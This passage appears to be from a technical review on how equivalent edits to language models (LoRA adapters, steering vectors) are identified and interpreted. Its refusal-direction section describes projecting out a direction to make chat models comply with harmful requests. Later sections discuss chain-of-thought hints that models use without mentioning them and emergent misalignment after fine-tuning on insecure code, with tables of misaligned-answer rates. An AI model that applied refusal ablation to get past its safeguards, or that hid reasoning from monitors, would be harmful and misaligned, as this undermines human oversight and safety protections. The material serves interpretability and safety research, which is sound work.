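At rank 1, M is a single nonzero number m, and the only way to rewrite the adapter without changing the edit is to replace b with b/m and a with ma. The two directions are therefore fixed up to scale and sign. If an adapter's activation a·x is largest in magnitude on the word "Wait", the same is true of every equivalent adapter, though a negative m flips its sign. This gives researchers who want readable adapters a good reason to choose rank 1.

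Even a unique direction can respond to several unrelated things. Ward and colleagues tested this on the 448 rank-1 components of their reasoning adapter. A language model described each component and judged whether its description fit all 64 of the passages that activated the component most strongly. They did the same for 60 neurons from each MLP in the base model. The language model judged that 22% of the adapter components had a single clear meaning, about the same share as for the neurons. When they trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 activations together, 62% of its roughly 2,000 features were judged to have a single clear meaning. So clearer units were available, but only as combinations of the components that the adapter's parameters single out.

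Masiak and colleagues go further and say that rank-1 activations necessarily mix meanings, since one direction must encode the entire fine-tune. That seems too strong for an adapter with 448 such directions, 22% of which received a clean label, though it is more plausible when someone adapts a single matrix. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because a language model assigned them after reading the top passages, and Ward and colleagues suspect that such methods often miss a feature's true role. When Ward and colleagues tried to steer with the directions, they needed more than 50 times the normal activation to see a noticeable effect.

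Changes in a rank-1 direction during training can also be misread. Turner and colleagues linked the onset of emergent misalignment to a rotation of the write vector, b. According to Masiak and colleagues, a 2026 workshop paper by Isayama, Ramirez and others found the same rotation when the training data are benign, so the rotation can occur without misalignment. The factor symmetry does not cause this problem, because the angle between b at two points in training is well defined apart from the sign. Some rotation is expected in any run, because b starts at zero and takes its first direction from the first batch of examples and the random starting value of a.

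### Averaging adapters

The factor symmetry causes a practical problem in federated learning, where participants such as hospitals or phones train on their own data and a server combines the results. Sending B and A takes little bandwidth, so the obvious method is for the server to average the Bs, average the As, and multiply the two averages. But the result is not the average of the participants' edits BᵢAᵢ, because it includes cross terms BᵢAⱼ, which pair one participant's output directions with another's input directions.

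*FedRot-LoRA* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with single numbers. One participant has B = 2 and A = 0.5, and another has B = 1.5 and A = 2/3. Both products are 1, but the averages of B and A multiply to about 1.02. That error is small, but averaging can also erase the edit entirely. If one participant has B = A = 1 and another has B = A = −1, both products are again 1, but the averages are zero.

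At higher ranks, reordering the inner units is enough to spoil an average. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *LEAN* that two participants with identical data could learn perfect adapters whose columns are in different orders, and that averaging the factors could give a useless result. For example, suppose one participant's factors are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and the other's are both the matrix that swaps the two coordinates. Both products are the identity, because swapping twice restores the original order. But the averaged factors have 0.5 in every position, and so does their product, which sends (2, −1) to (0.5, 0.5). A complete swap is an extreme case, because participants usually begin each round from the same shared factors, which limits how far their units can drift apart before the next average.

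The server can avoid the problem by multiplying each pair before averaging. The result generally has a higher rank than any participant's adapter, so the server has to send back more data. With rank-64 adapters for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, the pairs from eight participants contain as many numbers as the full matrix. Zhang and colleagues still average the factors separately, but have each participant first rotate its factors towards the previous round's shared factors. This aligns the participants' units better without changing any participant's update, and in their experiments with RoBERTa-Large and Llama 3 8B it consistently beat earlier federated methods. *Align Before Aggregation* (2026) proves that rotation alone cannot change the server's aggregate. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result because the proof applies to servers whose aggregate depends only on the products.

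### Reading adapters with another network

Other researchers train networks that take an adapter's weights as input and predict properties of the model, such as its accuracy or training data. These predictions should not change when someone replaces the factors with an equivalent pair. In 2024, Putterman and colleagues trained 3,900 rank-4 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, each on pictures of one celebrity and each from a random start, and tried to predict how well a model's images would match their prompts. A plain network that read the raw factors had an error of 0.047 on the adapters it had trained on and 0.988 on new ones, no better than guessing. A network built to give the same answer for every equivalent pair had an error of 0.111 on new adapters.

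Another network was given only the singular values of ΔW, which are the same for every equivalent pair but leave out a lot. Replacing B with −B reverses everything the adapter does and can ruin the model, yet every singular value stays the same. In a test on five attributes of the celebrities, this network was right 77% of the time, against 91% for the network built around the symmetry. But the best summary of ΔW evidently depends on the question, since the singular values did best of all at counting how many classes of image an adapter had trained on, with 73% against 47%.

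The later work by Han and colleagues feeds the complete SVD, directions included, to an ordinary transformer. They rewrote the factors of their test adapters with random invertible matrices. The predictions stayed nearly constant with the SVD step and degraded sharply without it. Raw factors can still be informative. On 10,000 Llama adapters trained for a science quiz, a network given raw factors predicted accuracy with a correlation of 0.92 to the true scores, compared with 0.99 for the SVD version. Training doesn't produce all equivalent pairs equally often, and since B starts at zero, its size alone probably indicates a good deal about how the training went.

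### Updates that differ only on inputs that never occur

So far we have held ΔW fixed, but behaviour doesn't determine ΔW either. If N is a matrix with Nx = 0 for every input x that reaches the adapted matrix, then ΔW and ΔW + N give identical outputs on those inputs.

Suppose, as in the model with two copies of one input, that x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Let ΔW be the identity and let N have rows (5, −5) and (0, 0), so ΔW + N has rows (6, −5) and (0, 1). Both updates return (3, 3) on the input (3, 3), and they agree on every other input that occurs. But the singular values of ΔW are both 1, while those of ΔW + N are about 7.8 and 0.77. An analyst looking at ΔW + N would find a dominant component that responds mainly to the difference between x₁ and x₂, which is always zero.

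LoRA training can leave parts like N in an update. Under plain gradient descent, each step changes the rows of A by a combination of the training inputs. If a direction v is orthogonal to all of those inputs, Av stays at its random initial value, A₀v. B does change, so the finished update sends v to (α/r)BA₀v, which depends partly on the seed. Full fine-tuning by the same method would leave ΔWv at exactly zero. Weight decay would shrink the leftover part.

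A realistic training set usually contains far more tokens than the matrix has input dimensions, so few directions are completely absent from it. But many are present only faintly, and the training data determine ΔW only loosely along them, as with the nearly equal scores in the earlier example. To describe what the adapted matrix does on real inputs, a researcher can first remove the undetermined part of ΔW by computing ΔWP, where P is the projection onto the space spanned by the inputs that occur. All updates that agree on those inputs have the same ΔWP. In the example, every entry of ΔWP is 0.5, whether ΔW is the identity or the matrix with rows (6, −5) and (0, 1).

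Edits that produce the same behaviour can differ even in ΔWP, because ΔWP covers every change to the matrix's output, including any that later layers ignore.

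## Steering directions that differ and have similar effects

Steering vectors are the simplest edits that later layers might partly ignore. If the layers after the steered one completely ignored some direction, a researcher could add any amount of that direction to the steering vector v without changing the words the model writes.

### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath build their case on this possibility. Let h be the activation at the steered layer, and let o(h) be the model's logits, the scores it gives to every item in its vocabulary before converting them to probabilities. For a small enough step cv,

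o(h + cv) ≈ o(h) + cJv

J is the Jacobian, a table with one row for each vocabulary item and one column for each coordinate of h. Each entry is the rate at which that item's logit changes as that coordinate moves. The null space of J is the set of directions v₀ with Jv₀ = 0. For any of them,

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect on the outputs. So do v + 2v₀ and v − 100v₀.

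Equivalent vectors can point in very different directions. Suppose h has three coordinates, and J copies the first two to the model's two outputs and drops the third. Then (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, −5) have the same effect, although they are perpendicular (their dot product is 4 + 1 − 5 = 0). The effect identifies only the first two coordinates. In general, it identifies only the projection of v onto the row space of J.

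More data may not help determine v. If the logits contain normally distributed noise with variance σ², the information matrix for v is JᵀJ/σ², which sends every null direction of J to zero. The matrix for many prompts is the sum of their individual matrices, and it sends a direction to zero only if every prompt's Jacobian does. So if the Jacobians share a null space, testing on a million prompts gives no information about the component of v in that space.

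This is the two-copies model again, with v₀ in place of (1, −1). The algebra is correct, but we stipulated equal inputs in the two-copies model, whereas we have to measure whether there is any direction that a language model ignores on every prompt.

### Whether real models have a null space

The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, and its vocabulary has about 128,000 items. The Jacobian therefore has about 30 times as many rows as columns and could have the full rank of 4,096, in which case its null space would contain only the zero vector.

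Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that full rank is possible and rely on the *effective* rank, which counts only singular values above some small fraction of the largest, such as 1/10,000. Their claim therefore depends on how small a change a tester can detect. If a direction has singular value s and a tester overlooks any output change smaller than ε, one can add up to ε/s of that direction unnoticed. With ε = 0.01 and s = 0.0001, the limit is 100 units, so adding 1,000 would be visible. The equivalent vectors fill a long, thin ellipsoid around v instead of an infinite plane, and the ellipsoid shrinks as the measurements improve.

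Some models have an exact null direction. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the stream's coordinates before any component reads them. Adding the same number to every coordinate therefore changes nothing downstream, on any prompt and at any strength. But this is only one direction out of 768 in the smallest GPT-2, and Llama and Qwen models don't have it because their normalisation rescales the stream without subtracting the average.

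Rescaling h also creates a null direction. After the last layer, doubling the length of h leaves the logits practically unchanged, because the final normalisation undoes the doubling. This null direction is h itself, which differs from prompt to prompt, so no fixed steering vector can lie along it for every prompt. When null directions vary between prompts, using several prompts helps determine v. If one prompt's Jacobian is zero only along the third coordinate and another's only along the second, the two prompts together determine v completely.

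J also describes only the effects of small steps from h, while steering vectors are often long. A direction that has no effect at h may have one at h + cv, and adding a large multiple of v₀ can move h outside the region where the linear formula holds.

To estimate the size of the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions along which activations vary substantially across prompts. This count can differ from the rank of the Jacobian. Suppose a model's output is h₁ + 10h₂, and h₂ is zero on all ordinary text. Because h₂ has no variance, the method would count it as null, yet steering along it has ten times the effect of steering along h₁. The method can also make the opposite error, if activations vary a lot along a direction that later layers don't use.

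Their counts are 57 active directions for Llama-3.1-8B and 139 for Qwen2.5-3B, and they put the null space at 86–94% of the activation space. Arithmetic not in their paper casts doubt on these percentages. Llama's activation space has 4,096 dimensions and Qwen's has 2,048, so the inactive shares should be 98.6% and 93.2%. The published percentages seem to come from dividing by 1,000, perhaps the number of activations in the sample, instead of by the width of the model, since 1 − 57/1,000 is 94.3% and 1 − 139/1,000 is 86.1%. A version of the paper that covers three traits gives a null space of only 20–25%, with about 3,200 active directions, so the estimate depends heavily on the method used.

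### Tests on Llama and Qwen

Equivalence could still hold in practice, and Venkatesh and Kurapath tested for it. They extracted a steering vector v for each of five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They then drew random vectors v⊥ at right angles to v, generated text with v and with v + v⊥, and scored both sets of text for the trait.

They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. The average d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Values below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible, so on this measure the extra vector made almost no difference. They also extracted vectors for the same trait by different methods and found cosines between −0.54 and +0.32. These vectors clearly differ, but many are still substantially related, since a chance cosine in Llama's stream is about 0.016.

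The significance of the first result depends on the length of v⊥ relative to v. In the three-trait version, v⊥ has length 1. If v has length 20, adding v⊥ turns it by less than three degrees, so similar text would be unsurprising whether or not the model has a null space. If v⊥ is as long as v, their sum lies at 45 degrees to v, and similar text would be more interesting.

A small d between v and v + v⊥ could also mean that neither vector does anything. To rule this out, one has to show that v makes text more formal than no steering does, which comparing v with v + v⊥ can't do. Worryingly, in the three-trait version, steering with v⊥ alone gave between 96% and 102% of the efficacy of v. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as evidence that orthogonal vectors work equally well. But v⊥ is random, and a random direction is unlikely to make text as formal as a vector built for the purpose. Suppose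 unsteered text scores 0.80 for formality, v raises it to 0.81, and v⊥ leaves it at 0.80. The ratio of the two steered scores is 99%, although v⊥ had no effect and v had hardly any.

Under the paper's protocol, the scores under v and v + v⊥ should have been highly correlated, and d should have been small. With ten random vectors per trait, the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41, so v and v + v⊥ often produced their most formal text on different prompts. Random sampling of the text could explain some of this, but equal averages are a weaker equivalence than the formula implies.

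The strongest evidence against the null-space reading comes from measurements of the logits. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moved the logits by 43.7, and adding the orthogonal vector v⊥ moved them by 40.9. A vector in the null space would have moved them by roughly zero. The trait scores did not reflect the change from adding v⊥.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also report that the logits under v and v + v⊥ are about 0.71 times as far apart as the logits under v and under a random vector of the same length. They do not compare this ratio with what geometry alone would predict. A model that stretched every direction equally, and therefore had no null space, would give the same ratio. With v⊥ as long as v, the distance from v to v + v⊥ is ‖v‖. A random vector of the same length is almost at right angles to v, so by Pythagoras its distance from v is about √2‖v‖. The ratio of these distances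 is about 1/√2, or 0.71.

Their other explanation for the similar scores is that the visible part of a random vector pushes thousands of logits in unrelated directions, and these pushes do not add up to more or less formality. They compare v to a steady wind and v⊥ to turbulence. This explanation seems plausible. It avoids the objections above and doesn't require a null space. A formality score is one number computed from a whole text, so many changes to the text don't affect it. The two vectors therefore can't be distinguished by formality scores alone, but they can be if the evidence includes the logits.

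### More than 800 orthogonal vectors for writing code

Random additions to v are a weak test because most of v remains. Jacob G-W (2024) looked for replacements with no component along v in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*.

Jacob G-W began with a steering vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python. The vector came from an existing method. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes how to find steering vectors without choosing a behaviour in advance. The method searches for a vector of fixed length that changes later activations as much as possible when added at an early layer. Another vector found this way, trained on a single arithmetic prompt, raised a small base model's accuracy on other instances of the task from 11% to 63%.

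The search for replacements went as follows:

1. Add the original vector at layer 8, run the model on one prompt, and record the average activation at layer 16.
2. Start a new vector at layer 8 and adjust it by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same average at layer 16.
3. After every adjustment, project the new vector onto the space orthogonal to the original and to all the replacements found so far.
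4. Add the result to the list and begin again.

The stream has 2,048 dimensions, so the list could hold at most 2,048 vectors. It reached 1,558 before the new vectors began to shrink to zero. Most of the vectors up to somewhere in the 800s made the model write code, usually in Python but sometimes in JavaScript or another language. By around the 1,032nd vector, most no longer did.

Jacob G-W also measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities under each replacement and under the original. The divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, stayed close to zero until about the 700th vector and then became erratic. This measurement covers one position in one prompt, although Jacob G-W reports that the behaviour carried over to other prompts.

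The replacement vectors had norms of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. When Jacob G-W scaled some of them down to a norm of 7, the model stopped writing code and answered as it would have without steering.

Commenters on the post proposed that all these vectors contain a little of one shared direction. Let d be a unit vector that the later layers treat as an instruction to write code, and suppose that only the component along d matters. Let û₁, û₂ and so on be the replacements, each scaled to length 1. Because they are orthogonal, we can use them as coordinate axes. The squared coordinates of d along some of the axes can't add up to more than its squared length, so

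Σᵢ (ûᵢ·d)² ≤ 1

Each term is a squared cosine. If 800 vectors all have the same cosine with d, that cosine can be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. A vector of norm 20 with that cosine has a component of 0.71 along d. The original vector, with norm 7, would need a cosine of 0.10 to have the same component. The longer vectors can therefore match the original's component along d with a smaller cosine, so having 800 of them is not a contradiction.

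If this is right, about 0.1% of each replacement's squared length lies along the direction that produces the effect, compared with about 1% of the original's. Anyone who called one of these vectors the model's representation of code would be applying that label to a vector made up almost entirely of other components.

The explanation can be tested with random vectors. In 2,048 dimensions, the typical size of a chance cosine is about 0.022, so 0.035 is only 1.6 times the typical value. By the normal distribution, about one random vector in eighteen would have a cosine with d at least that high. If only the component along d matters, about the same fraction of random vectors, scaled to norm 20, should make the model write code.

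The simplest version of the explanation also predicts that the average of the vectors should work, because if every vector has a component of 0.71 along d, so does their average. But when Jacob G-W steered with the average of the first 20 replacements, the model did not write code. One commenter pointed out that averaging n orthogonal vectors of norm 20 gives a vector of norm 20/√n, which is 4.5 for n = 20, and that even single replacements fail at norm 7. Jacob G-W then multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length, and the model wrote code again.

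This is consistent with the idea that the vectors combine, but not with the linear explanation. Shrinking a single vector reduces its component along d, whereas averaging 20 of them leaves that component unchanged and shrinks only the parts that the linear explanation treats as irrelevant. If those parts were irrelevant, the plain average would have worked.

A nonlinear effect can produce this pattern. Suppose the tendency to write code depends on v₁² + v₂², and the model writes code when that sum reaches 9. The orthogonal vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3) both succeed. Their average, (1.5, 1.5), gives 4.5 and fails. Multiplying the average by √2 gives (2.12, 2.12), which reaches 9 and succeeds. Every direction in the plane works equally well, so there is no single code direction. This is at most a partial explanation, because it doesn't explain why the original vector succeeds at norm 7 while the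 others need 20.

Another commenter found that, on an ordinary question about feeding a cat, the layer 16 activations under different code vectors had high cosine similarity with one another, while those under random vectors had low similarity. Eight layers had thus turned orthogonal inputs into nearly parallel outputs. Jacob G-W had trained the vectors to have this effect, but on a different prompt.

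A critic could object that nobody would extract such vectors by ordinary means, so they are irrelevant to interpreting a vector that averages real activations. Their length partly supports this objection, because vectors that need a norm of 20 may push the model into states it never reaches by itself. But Jacob G-W did not penalise length, so shorter replacements may exist. Under the linear explanation, each vector needs a component of 0.71 along d, and at most (R/0.71)² orthogonal vectors of norm R can have one. That allows about 800 vectors for R = 20 and still about 98 for R = 7.

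### Several directions for refusal

The best-studied steering vectors are for refusal, and researchers have found several of them by methods used in practice. Arditi and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses a request. They computed it as the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and projecting it out makes the model comply with harmful ones.

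Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent rather than by taking a difference of means. They adjusted a vector until it met three conditions: adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, removing it made the model answer harmful ones, and removing it left answers to harmless requests unchanged. Projecting out the resulting directions switched refusal off about as well as projecting out the difference of means, and subtracting them worked better on average.

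The optimised directions also had milder side effects. Projecting out the difference of means lowered Qwen 2.5 14B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 70.8 to 63.3, while projecting out the optimised direction lowered it only to 67.9. Across seven models, the drop in accuracy was 40% smaller on average with the optimised direction. A second test can therefore distinguish two directions with similar effects on refusal.

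Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for sets of refusal directions. They trained orthogonal vectors b₁, b₂ and so on so that every combination with non-negative coefficients also controls refusal. These combinations form a cone. If b₁ and b₂ span one, then b₁ + b₂ and 3b₁ + b₂ are refusal directions too, as are infinitely many others between b₁ and b₂. They found cones of several dimensions. Adding any vector in a cone increases refusal, so no single vector in it is "the refusal direction".

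Two orthogonal directions can still be part of the same mechanism. Suppose a layer reads direction a and writes direction b in response, and b causes the refusal. Even if a and b are exactly orthogonal, projecting out a also removes b from later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that removing one direction leave the other's activity unaffected across the layers. They still found several directions that met it. Meeting this criterion is better evidence for distinct mechanisms than a cosine of zero, because it depends on what the model does with the vectors.

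Vectors from different methods can also work through the same mechanisms. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared three refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. One was a difference of means, one came from training on the text of suitable responses, and one came from training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. All three acted at the same layer, and the cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.10 to 0.42.

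For each vector, Cheng and colleagues traced which connections between the model's components carried the effect. They ran the model with and without steering, estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference, and kept the most important ones as a circuit. In Gemma, about 900 of 8,790 connections were enough to recover 85% of the difference-of-means vector's effect. When they compared a smaller circuit for one vector with a larger circuit for another, generally at least about 90% of the smaller circuit's connections were also in the larger one. Random selections of the same sizes would overlap by at most about 15%.

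They then steered with one vector while letting its effect pass only through another vector's circuit. The effect persisted in every combination, whereas a random circuit twice the size recovered less than 10% of it. For these three vectors, then, claims about which connections carry the effect don't depend on the choice of vector, but claims about the vector's direction do.

This result has two possible explanations. The vectors may share a component that produces most of their effect, as the code vectors would under the linear explanation. Cheng and colleagues have some evidence for this, since they could set 85–96% of a vector's coordinates to zero and keep most of its effect, and the methods agreed on a small subset of the coordinates that mattered. Alternatively, the overlap may arise at the end of the process, because any vector that makes a model refuse has to produce the same kind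 of opening words. A shared circuit would then be better evidence of how the model writes refusals than of what the vectors have in common.

The number of refusal directions also depends on what counts as refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4–0.6, and several pairs were close to orthogonal. Yet steering with any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

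Suppose each direction is the sum of a common part and a private part, and the private parts are orthogonal to the common part and to one another. The cosine between two directions is then the share of squared length that lies in the common part. At a cosine of 0.5, that share is half, which could be enough for two different directions to steer alike. The findings of *There Is More to Refusal* are broadly consistent with this account. Using sparse autoencoders, it found a core of features common to all the categories, and category-specific features that affect the style of the refusal. The nearly orthogonal pairs fit less well, because on this account they would share almost nothing.

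A researcher who only counts refusals would treat these 11 directions as one edit, but the directions are not equivalent if the style of the refusals is also part of the evidence.

### Steering a model to acknowledge hints

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Safety researchers would like to monitor it, but a model may rely on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark attributed to a Stanford professor, and steered three models to acknowledge the hints.

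The four steering vectors were built in different ways. Two were differences of means, one from the model's own reasoning and one from templated text. The other two were trained by gradient descent to make certain sentences more likely. For one vector, those sentences acknowledged the particular hint, and for the other, they only expressed a general intention to consider hints. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, each vector raised Gemma 3 12B's rate of acknowledgement by 24 to 28 percentage points.

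Nguyen and colleagues also compared the directions. They did this on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with the professor's hint:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two differences of means | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| Cosine between the two optimised vectors | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Largest cosine (in absolute value) between a difference of means and an optimised vector | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
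| Change in acknowledgement with the difference of means from the model's own reasoning | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.06 |

They conclude that similar behaviour does not imply a shared direction. The third row supports the claim that the directions differ, since cosines of 0.04 or less are close to what chance would give. The last row weakens the claim that the behaviour is similar, because the vectors had little effect on GPQA, and vectors with almost no effect will behave alike whatever their directions. Even for the largest model, the 90% confidence interval around +0.06 includes zero. The large and similar effects occurred on MMLU, so the cosines between the vectors built for MMLU would matter most.

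The MMLU effect was +0.28 at a steering strength of 2.5, +0.26 at 5 and +0.28 at 7.5. This is odd, because if a vector encodes an instruction to acknowledge hints, one might expect tripling its strength to increase the effect, unless 2.5 is already enough to saturate it. Nguyen and colleagues note that they can't say where the effect begins or levels off. A random vector of the same length would be a useful comparison. If it also raised acknowledgement, we wouldn't need to explain the agreement between the four methods by what their vectors represent.

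A vector built for one hint or set of questions also worked about as well in another setting as the vector built for that setting. Across sets of questions, a transferred vector's effect had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of the test setting's own vector, but only 0.22 with its own effect in the setting it came from. Shared test items inflate the first figure, which falls to 0.75 when Nguyen and colleagues use separate halves of the items, though part of the drop comes from the smaller samples. It is hard to maintain that a vector represents something as narrow as "acknowledgement of the professor's remark" when a vector built from a different hint has much the same effect.

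For Gemma 3 12B, the vector built on BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles, also increased acknowledgement on MMLU, even though its cosine with the MMLU vector was only 0.04. But the BBH vector is added at layer 3 and the MMLU vector at layer 10. Nguyen and colleagues treat the two as comparable because every layer adds to the same residual stream. However, each layer's output also depends on what is already in the stream, so adding the BBH vector at layer 3 may lead the layers in between to produce something close to the MMLU vector by layer 10. The vectors that did not align in their comparisons all came from early layers, which is consistent with this explanation. To test it, one could add the BBH vector at layer 3, record how the stream changes at layer 10, and take the cosine of that change with the MMLU vector.

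## What changes when the same edit is trained again

Jacob G-W and Wollschläger and colleagues found rival steering vectors by searching for them. Retraining an edit with a new seed is simpler, but it finds only the equivalent edits that one training procedure tends to reach.

### What a new seed can show

In the two-copies model, one run ended at (0.9, 0.1) and another at (0.2, 0.8). The second run refutes the claim that the data made the model rely on medical content. In general, two equally good runs with different results are enough to refute a claim that the result is unique.

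Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement. If every run starts at exactly (0, 0), every run ends at (0.5, 0.5), whatever the seed. A hundred runs would agree perfectly because they share a starting point, even though (1, 0) fits the data just as well.

Steering vectors show the same contrast. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computed difference-of-means vectors from random subsets of the activation pairs in 36 datasets. For most datasets, the vector from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs. But when Wang and colleagues used gradient descent to train a vector that made Gemma 3 12B treat a made-up name as a particular numerical function, the vectors from five runs had low cosine similarity to one another. The difference of means is more reproducible because it has no random start, but that doesn't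 make it the only vector that works or the right one to interpret.

Agreement between runs limits how common exceptions can be. If a share p of runs would break a claim, the chance that n runs all satisfy it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 10, this chance falls to 5% at p = 0.26, so even when ten runs agree, about a quarter of all runs could still break the claim. For n = 3, it falls to 5% only at p = 0.63. These limits apply only to the recipe that produced the runs, so a different method, rank or dataset needs its own runs.

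### Weights, activations and behaviour across runs

Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, trained LoRA adapters for seven versions of the image model CLIP on eight classification tasks, with three seeds for each combination. For the same model and task, updates from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.424. Accuracy was almost identical across the three sets of runs, averaging 90.34% with a standard deviation of 0.02 points. If we treat each update as a common part plus an unrelated private part, as we did for the refusal directions, about 42% of its squared length is common and 58% is specific to the run.

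Random updates of the same rank and size had a typical cosine of about 0.0003. Adapters for different tasks on the same model averaged 0.014, about 50 times the random figure. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compared 150 adapters trained on different documents and found an average cosine of only 0.0066, yet even the least similar pair was 192 standard deviations above the random value of zero. A cosine above chance may therefore show only that two adapters share a base model and a recipe. For a claim about the task, it is better to compare 0.424 with 0.014 than with 0.0003.

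Training with a different seed changes some parts of an update more than others. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Qwen3-4B on worked mathematics solutions with two seeds. The cosine between the two updates was 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. The leading output directions of the two updates had a cosine of 0.99, while the leading input directions had a cosine of only 0.07. Nikolich and colleagues attribute this to the random initialization of A.

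The first training step shows why this happens. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapted matrix, and suppose it has a single component, G = g·uvᵀ. Since B starts at zero, the first step makes it a negative multiple of GA₀ᵀ, and the update is then proportional to

−GA₀ᵀA₀ = −g·u(A₀ᵀA₀v)ᵀ

The output direction is u for every seed. The input direction is A₀ᵀA₀v instead of v, and it is mostly random. If A₀ has r rows and k columns of independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, the input directions from two seeds have an expected cosine of about r/(r + k). For r = 32 and k = 2,560, this is 0.012. Further training moves A and can bring the input directions closer together, which fits the higher agreement at higher learning rates. In this experiment, a claim about the adapter's output direction would still hold with a new seed, unlike a claim about its input direction.

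Using the same seed can also make two methods look more alike than they are. Nikolich and colleagues trained with the same seed on all solutions and on only the correct ones, and the two updates had a cosine similarity of 0.996. Changing the seed altered the weights far more than changing the training objective did.

Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, adapted a multimodal model to predict brain activity in people watching television and films. They trained it with 15 seeds and compared all 105 pairs of runs. Agreement between runs was close to zero for the weight updates, rose through the adapted layers, and was close to one for the predictions. Part of the final agreement must come from the linear readout, which they fitted to the same brain recordings in every run. But agreement had already risen in the layers before the readout,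 so very different weight updates were producing similar changes in activation.

### How to report ten runs

Suppose a researcher trains ten adapters on bad medical advice. Only the seed changes between runs. Ten runs give 45 pairs. The researcher also trains ten adapters on good medical advice and ten on code, with the same recipe, and compares the updates to one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The first three rows of this table are invented:

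| Comparison | Pairs | Range of cosines | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice with bad advice | 45 | 0.31 to 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Bad advice with good advice | 100 | 0.22 to 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Bad advice with code | 100 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Random updates | – | typically within 0.0005 of zero | 0 |

The last row uses the earlier rule that a chance cosine is about 1/√d. Here d is the number of entries in the matrix, so the chance cosine is about 1/4,096, or 0.00024, even if the matrix is low rank.

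Most of the 0.40 agreement also appears between bad and good advice, where the value is 0.28, so it probably concerns medical content or the format of the answers. Only the difference between the two values could reflect harmfulness. Reporting just 0.40 and the random value would make the agreement look like strong evidence about harmful advice.

The 45 pairs are not independent, because each run appears in nine of them. If one of the ten runs differed from the rest, nine pairs would have low cosines, and a reader might mistake one unusual run for disagreement in a fifth of the evidence. *Mostly Reading* accounts for this by shuffling labels across adapters rather than pairs when it tests for a pattern. The researcher should also report each run's score on the behaviour, since a low cosine between a run that learned the task and one that didn't is not evidence about equivalent edits.

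### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data

New seeds leave the method unchanged. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, changed the method as well. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure coding tasks that Betley and colleagues had used for GPT-4o, once with rank-32 LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, and repeated both with five seeds. Each model gave 800 answers to eight questions unrelated to code, and another language model judged them. For the instruction-tuned version, the percentages of misaligned answers were:

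| Seed | LoRA, insecure code | LoRA, secure code | Full fine-tuning, insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 5.12 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 5.50 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Drake and Eberstadt pool seeds 1 to 4 for their main comparison, which gives emergent misalignment rates of 3.4% for LoRA and 0.3% for full fine-tuning. The version without instruction tuning shows the same pattern at lower rates. But LoRA did not produce emergent misalignment with seed 4, so someone who had trained only with that seed would have reported that LoRA is safe on these data.

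The two recipes also differed in learning rate, software and hardware. When Drake and Eberstadt trained with LoRA using the same software and learning rate as full fine-tuning, 3.5% of answers were still misaligned.

A more serious problem is that the fully fine-tuned model answered most questions with code. At seed 0, 702 of its 800 answers were code and only 87 were coherent prose, so few of them could express a misaligned opinion. At half the learning rate, it wrote 429 coherent prose answers, of which 7 (1.6%) were misaligned. With LoRA at seed 0, 6.1% of coherent prose answers were misaligned. The difference between the methods therefore looks real, but smaller than the gap between their headline rates.

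### Two claims about a persona direction

Drake and Eberstadt also compared activations. Their persona direction is the difference between the mean activations for misaligned and aligned answers. For each fine-tuned model, they measured the shift in average activations from the original model on a fixed set of texts, and took the cosine between that shift and the persona direction.

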